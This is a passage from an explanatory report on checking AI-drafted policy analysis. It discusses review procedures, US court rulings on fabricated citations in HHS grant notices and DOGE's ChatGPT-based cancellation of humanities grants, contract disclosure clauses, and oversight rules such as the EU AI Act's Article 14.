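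**A specialist asks what is missing.** The specialist first receives only the question and lists what a memo on it should cover. A transport economist, for example, would probably list existing discounts, which the draft omits. If she read the draft first, its framing might limit what she thought of, because expertise only partly protects against automation bias. After making her list, she reads the draft and judges the claims the analyst sent her.

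The evidence for these steps varies. The times are guesses for a memo with 40 claims and 12 sources:

| Step | Support | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | Experiments on deciding first, with mixed results | 1 hour |
| Separating and sorting claims | Mostly reasoning; one experiment on data analysis supports separating | 1 hour |
| Opening every source | Experiment on links; people who opened them did better, but had chosen to | 6 hours |
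| Recalculating key figures | Reasoning, consistent with the studies of easily checked explanations | 2 hours |
| Specialist's list and review | Reasoning | 2 hours |

In the data analysis experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, users were better able to verify a model's work when it was broken into subgoals and assumptions they could edit. But separating claims can backfire if the analyst relies on the model's own score for each one, as people did with the scores for reasoning steps.

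An office could test the whole procedure by planting errors in old memos and randomly assigning analysts to review them with the procedure or as usual. It should count both the planted errors analysts miss and the correct claims they remove, because otherwise a team could score best by deleting half of every memo.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

One objection is that twelve hours of review defeats the purpose of using a model. The Central Bank of Ireland's staff saved 17 minutes on their document task, which is less than the half-hour it can take to read one source properly. If an analyst can write a sound memo on her own in ten hours, using a model adds three hours when drafting takes one hour and checking takes twelve.

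But much of the checking is work the analyst would have to do anyway, because writing the memo herself would also require reading the 12 sources and calculating the cost. If that memo would take her 20 hours, including review, using the model saves her seven. An office that compares the 20 hours with a one-hour unchecked draft will report a saving of 19 hours, but 12 of those come from skipping the analysis.

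The procedure also takes much less time than checking all 40 claims separately, which would take about 23 hours. She can shorten it further by asking the model for a draft with fewer claims, or by giving it the sources she has already read. For a routine memo with little at stake, she can stop after the quick checks, because the remaining claims may not be worth the time to check.

For some memos, even the shorter review will take longer than writing without a model. The analyst can then write the memo herself and ask the model only for objections to it.

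## How courts, contracts and rules respond

An office that adopts a review procedure voluntarily can also skip it and hope nobody finds the mistakes. Courts, contracts and regulations can discourage this by imposing penalties. US courts already do so under a law much older than language models.

### What US law requires of an agency's reasoning

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, people harmed by a federal agency's decision can ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious". Judges usually check whether the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. They decide whether the decision is reasonable and reasonably explained, and may not substitute their own policy for the agency's.

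A judge also considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so an agency generally can't defend a decision in court with better evidence it found afterwards. Deloitte, by contrast, could replace its invented sources with real ones and stand by its findings.

None of this depends on what tool produced the draft. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*. ChatGPT will readily recommend that the Environmental Protection Agency lower its limit for ozone in the air from 70 parts per billion to 60, and will give plausible reasons. The agency could not lawfully adopt the new limit on that basis alone. It would still have to review the health evidence, compare the proposed limit with alternatives, including the current one, and explain its choice.

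Suppose a US agency had used the paragraph about free bus travel to justify a regulation. An opponent's lawyer could expose the invented evaluation in minutes and, with a little more work, the misreported survey and the wrong annual cost. The 30% rise in journeys would be harder to attack, because judges tend to defer to agencies on technical questions. A judge could not know whether the 5,000 jobs would appear, and could ask only whether the agency had explained its forecast.

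The law is more useful against the omission, because agencies have to respond to significant public comments. If a bus company pointed out that unemployed people under 25 already travel at half price, the agency would have to address the discount or risk losing in court. Public comment can expose a gap that a reviewer of the draft would miss, but only if someone who knows about it writes in.

### The teen pregnancy grants

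A recent case shows how a court can treat fabricated citations under this standard. Congress has funded teen pregnancy prevention since 2010 and provided $101 million for 2026. After administrative costs, three quarters of the money was for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation had proven effective, and the rest was for developing and testing new ones.

On 23 June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited grant applications on new terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), applicants would have to teach abstinence and promote "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health. Three days later, HHS terminated existing grants, cancelling 53 of 67 according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention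 Program* (2026). Hennepin County in Minnesota, another county and two non-profits sued in July.

A declaration filed by the plaintiffs examined seven articles cited in the notices inviting applications. Two appeared to be completely made up. Three others were not in the journals named, though their titles resembled those of articles in other journals. An HHS official who looked up two of the seven at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one of these five. Looking up all seven would have taken about half an hour.

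Judge Christopher Cooper quoted this count in his opinion of 19 August. He wrote that some of the studies appeared not to exist or not to support the claims made for them, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". But he did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI. Ordinary carelessness is an unlikely explanation for five bad references out of seven, so it is reasonable to suspect AI. The only evidence, though, is the kind of mistake, whereas Deloitte confirmed in writing that it had used AI.

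Some press reports made the problem with the citations sound more certain or more central to the case than it was. NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reports that Cooper flagged citations to papers "that do not exist", omitting his qualifier "appear". HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) says he blocked the changes and ruled that HHS had backed them with apparently non-existent studies, which could lead readers to think the studies decided the case.

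### Why HHS lost the first round

The citations take up only a few lines of the 61-page opinion. *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026), the one-page order that blocks the policy, doesn't mention the citations or AI. Cooper had several other reasons to conclude that the policy was probably arbitrary and capricious.

HHS required applicants to avoid "normalizing" sexual activity among minors but did not define the term, so Hennepin County could not tell whether any programme that discussed sex would be acceptable. HHS also required abstinence teaching, even though Congress had set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence-only programmes, and it did not address evidence that such programmes are generally ineffective. HHS cut the funding period from five years to two without explaining why it had abandoned its earlier view that less than five years was too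 short.

The requirement to promote body literacy had a more basic problem. Most of the money was for repeating programmes already proven effective, but there may have been no such programme for body literacy. HHS acknowledged in its own notice a "near absence" of standards for teaching it, and the plaintiffs presented evidence that no existing programme centred on it.

The ruling doesn't depend on the seven articles. All of the court's objections would remain if HHS deleted the articles from its notices. Most would remain even if the articles were all real, because a good study of body literacy would not define "normalizing" or explain the shorter funding period. The citations do support one of the court's criticisms, that HHS had little evidence for body literacy.

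HHS barely defended the policy's merits, arguing that a full discussion was impossible in an emergency hearing. Its lawyer suggested that not every programme would have to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper called these qualifications potentially sensible but gave them no weight, because they came from the lawyer and contradicted what HHS had published.

The ruling is preliminary. Cooper decided that the plaintiffs were likely to win, and a fuller review of the evidence will follow. Georgetown Law's list of major filings in the case up to 16 September includes no appeal.

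The remedy is also limited. HHS may not apply the new policy while the case continues, but it may reopen applications on the old terms. Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants, because it is unclear whether his court can do so or whether the claim belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government.

The court ruled eight weeks after publication, which is fast for a court, but organisations had already begun laying off staff. One county expected to lose most of the value of three years of research if its funding was not restored within two months. By late September, with less than a week left in the financial year, HHS had spent about $500,000 of the $101 million, according to a letter from members of Congress that NPR obtained. The half-hour check would have exposed the bad references before any of this happened, though it would not have fixed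 the policy's other faults.

### The humanities grants

In another case, nobody doubts that the government used a language model. In April 2025, it cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and documentaries. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, calls this the largest mass termination of awarded grants in the agency's history.

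Two DOGE staff members had given ChatGPT descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. They wanted a yes or no followed by an explanation, all in less than 120 characters. They did not tell ChatGPT how they defined DEI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

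According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. It also flagged a study of the plastics industry's influence on local policy with the explanation "#DEI", and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted ChatGPT's answers wholesale as the basis for the terminations.

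On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the grant terminations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" (WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026). The classifications were the government's own because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and used the answers.

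McMahon's constitutional ruling does not depend on ChatGPT's accuracy, because cancelling grants that touched on disfavoured ideas would have been unconstitutional even if every grant had been classified correctly. The prompt asked whether a grant related "at all" to DEI, and many of the answers were fairly literal responses to that wording. As with the tariff formula, a better model would not have corrected a bad question unless its output had included an objection and the officials had listened.

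The saved conversation helped the plaintiffs. Ascher observes that such open evidence of a discriminatory motive is extremely rare in constitutional cases, because officials seldom write down such reasons. Keeping prompts makes an agency's decisions easier to examine, but the outcome of this case gives officials a reason to delete them. A rule requiring agencies to keep prompts would therefore be more useful than merely expecting them to.

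This ruling came 13 months after the terminations. McMahon permanently barred them and ordered the government to withdraw its letters, but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. It was unclear at the time whether the government would appeal, and Ascher's article, published eight weeks later, mentions no appeal.

### Whether models belong in rulemaking

The most ambitious plans, such as DOGE's deregulation tool, give models most of the work of making or repealing regulations. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* adds that the Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to use Google's Gemini to write proposed regulations. A practical argument for using models this way is that the federal government has lost many staff, and the next administration may have a lot of work and fewer people to do it.

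In the same essay, Ascher accepts part of this argument and suggests treating a model like a junior employee, whose work a manager always reviews. An agency should produce no more text with a model than its staff can properly examine. It should avoid using a model where checking the answer would take as much effort as doing the analysis. For example, a lawyer can check a model's claim that a regulation is consistent with one court decision by reading that decision, but to check a claim that it is consistent with all relevant decisions, she would have to do the research herself.

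Reviewers should see the prompts as well as the answers, so they can notice leading questions. For example, a reviewer who saw only the answer "yes" for a whaling museum would learn much less than one who also saw DOGE's question.

Even diligent review may not replace the thinking that goes into a first draft. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." This fits the evidence that people who had a rough answer of their own relied less on a model's, though this is only a correlation.

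Coglianese argues in The Regulatory Review that an agency may rely on a tool, even for fairly important tasks, if tests show the tool does them well. If a tool has proven better than people, deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary and capricious too. But such tests require a task that comes up often enough for someone to count the mistakes. The Environmental Protection Agency sets one national ozone limit, so nobody can test a chatbot on a thousand similar decisions.

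His example of a tool used without such validation is DOGE's review of health care contracts for military veterans. Staff asked a language model which contracts did not directly support patient care, and its answer apparently included some for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

Ascher and Coglianese both allow models in rulemaking but reject a chatbot's answer as a sufficient reason for a policy. Ascher's main test for whether an output is safe to use is whether officials can check the output itself, while Coglianese gives more weight to the tool's record on similar work. If a model sorts 10,000 public comments, staff can't check its classifications without redoing the work. That counts against using the model under Ascher's test, but good results from past consultations could justify it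 under Coglianese's. Ascher himself suggests comparing a model's summaries with an agency's own analysis of earlier comments.

A model with high overall accuracy can still create legal risk. Suppose it reviews 10,000 comments on a proposed regulation, and only ten raise objections that the agency must answer. If the model misses one of those ten and handles every other comment correctly, it is 99.99% accurate, but a court could strike down the regulation because of the missed comment. A useful test would therefore focus on how many of the important objections a tool finds, much more than on its overall accuracy.

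This is a good argument for using narrow tools where tests measure the mistakes that matter and people can still look for the rare, serious ones. It does not support asking a general chatbot where to set the ozone limit and adopting its answer.

### Disclosure in contracts

Agencies and ministries also buy analysis from consultants, and courts do not normally examine their reports before officials use them. After the Deloitte cases, an obvious response is to require contractors to disclose their use of AI.

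A disclosure clause helps a client decide what to check, but the client still has to find the errors. If Deloitte had disclosed that AI tools completed its citations, the Australian employment department would have had a reason to look them up before accepting the report. The department had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code, but that gave it no information about the citations. A clause would therefore have to require disclosure for each task, including clerical ones that a consultant might not think worth mentioning.

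Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. If 19 of 20 contractors declare that they used a language model, the declaration hardly helps a department choose which reports to check. The one contractor that declares nothing may have used no AI, or its staff may have used a chatbot without telling anyone.

A clause about the work itself would avoid both problems. The contractor could promise that a named person has opened every source, and supply the supporting passage with each citation. The client could then check a random sample without having to prove how an error arose. Like the arbitrary and capricious standard, the clause would apply whatever tool the contractor had used. These checks would catch an invented book and make a misreported survey easier to spot. They would do little about an unsuitable assumption, because a contractor can quote a source accurately and still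 apply it to the wrong situation.

Assigning somebody to look up references may achieve more than raising penalties. Deloitte repaid A$97,587, so even with only a one-in-five chance of discovery, the expected refund would have been about A$19,500. That alone should have justified the time needed to look up 200 references, which is about 17 hours at five minutes each.

### Rules for particular uses

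Other rules apply before anyone makes a mistake, but only to certain uses. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The precautions included testing a system before use, assessing its likely effects, monitoring it, training its operators and providing for human oversight.

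This approach suits a system that makes the same kind of recommendation many times, because testers can measure its error rate. DOGE's use of ChatGPT might well have qualified, and a pilot on 50 grants would have quickly revealed the whaling museum problem. A model that filled in references for HHS would probably not have qualified, because its output would not have been the main basis for the decision.

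Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, their own tendency to rely on the system too much. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, policing, migration and eligibility for public benefits.

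Drafting a policy paper is not on the list of high-risk uses. If a ministry used one model to recommend free bus travel for everyone under 25 and another to decide which unemployed people should receive a travel benefit, the rules might cover only the second model, even though a bad recommendation from the first could affect everyone in that age group.

| Instrument | When it applies | Errors it can catch | Errors it is likely to miss |
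|---|---|---|---|
| Court review of US agencies | After a decision, if somebody affected sues | Invented sources, missing reasons, ignored objections | Plausible assumptions, and anything nobody challenges |
| Disclosure of AI use by contractors | When the client receives the work, or earlier | None directly, but it can prompt a check | Errors in tasks the contractor did not disclose |
| US rules for high-impact AI | Before and during use | Frequent errors that testing can measure | One-off errors in drafts and footnotes |
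| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | From December 2027, for high-risk uses | Wrong recommendations that an overseer can recognise | Errors in policy papers, which are not on the list |

Knowing that a system can fail is also a weak safeguard, as Skitka's flight simulator experiment showed. Article 14 will be more effective if developers make mistakes easier to see than if they add another warning to the screen.

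### Whether the human reviewer only takes the blame

Several of these rules rely on a person to review a model's output, and critics argue that this reviewer may be there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The reviewer absorbs the responsibility for a failure she had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

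Reviewers can easily be assigned more cases than they have time to read. Suppose a benefits officer must approve or reject 60 AI recommendations in a seven-hour day, and reading a file properly takes 30 minutes. She can read 14 files. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, there are three errors a day, and she will miss about 2.3 of them on average even if she catches every error in the files she reads. Her name is on all 60 decisions, and her employer can say that a human reviewed each one, although she had time to read fewer than a quarter of the files.

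The case of the humanities grants nearly fits the critics' description. The Spokesman-Review reports that DOGE put the signature of the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, on the termination letters. McMahon found that DOGE, not the chairman or anyone else at the agency, had carried out the terminations. Even so, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the Free Speech Center's summary of the case, attributes the cancellations to McDonald, whose name was on the letters.

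But the court was able to trace responsibility to the people who had made the decisions because the plaintiffs had obtained documents and questioned the two DOGE staff members under oath. Most mistakes never lead to a lawsuit, and an internal inquiry may stop at whoever signed.

Human review can also change the outcome. In the Scottish test of Consult, officials changed the themes for 40% of the replies. They knew the subject, could see each reply in full and were free to overrule the tool. Some of their changes may have been wrong, but they were clearly not just approving the tool's output. The criticism therefore applies strongly to review without time or authority, but much less to human review in general.

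People in experiments by Le and Kunz were less complacent when they felt they might have to justify their checking, so accountability can help. But it doesn't give a benefits officer enough time to read 60 files in a day. If her employer punishes her for every error that gets through, she may reject more of the model's recommendations without reading them, including correct ones, or look for another job.

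A regulator could distinguish real review from nominal review by asking how much time reviewers have for each case, compared with the time it takes to read one, and what share of known errors they catch when these are planted among ordinary cases. Few rules require either figure. The share of recommendations that reviewers reject is less useful alone, because a low figure could mean that the model is good or that reviewers aren't reading the cases. An employer has no good reason to hold reviewers responsible for the errors they miss if it can't show that they catch planted ones.
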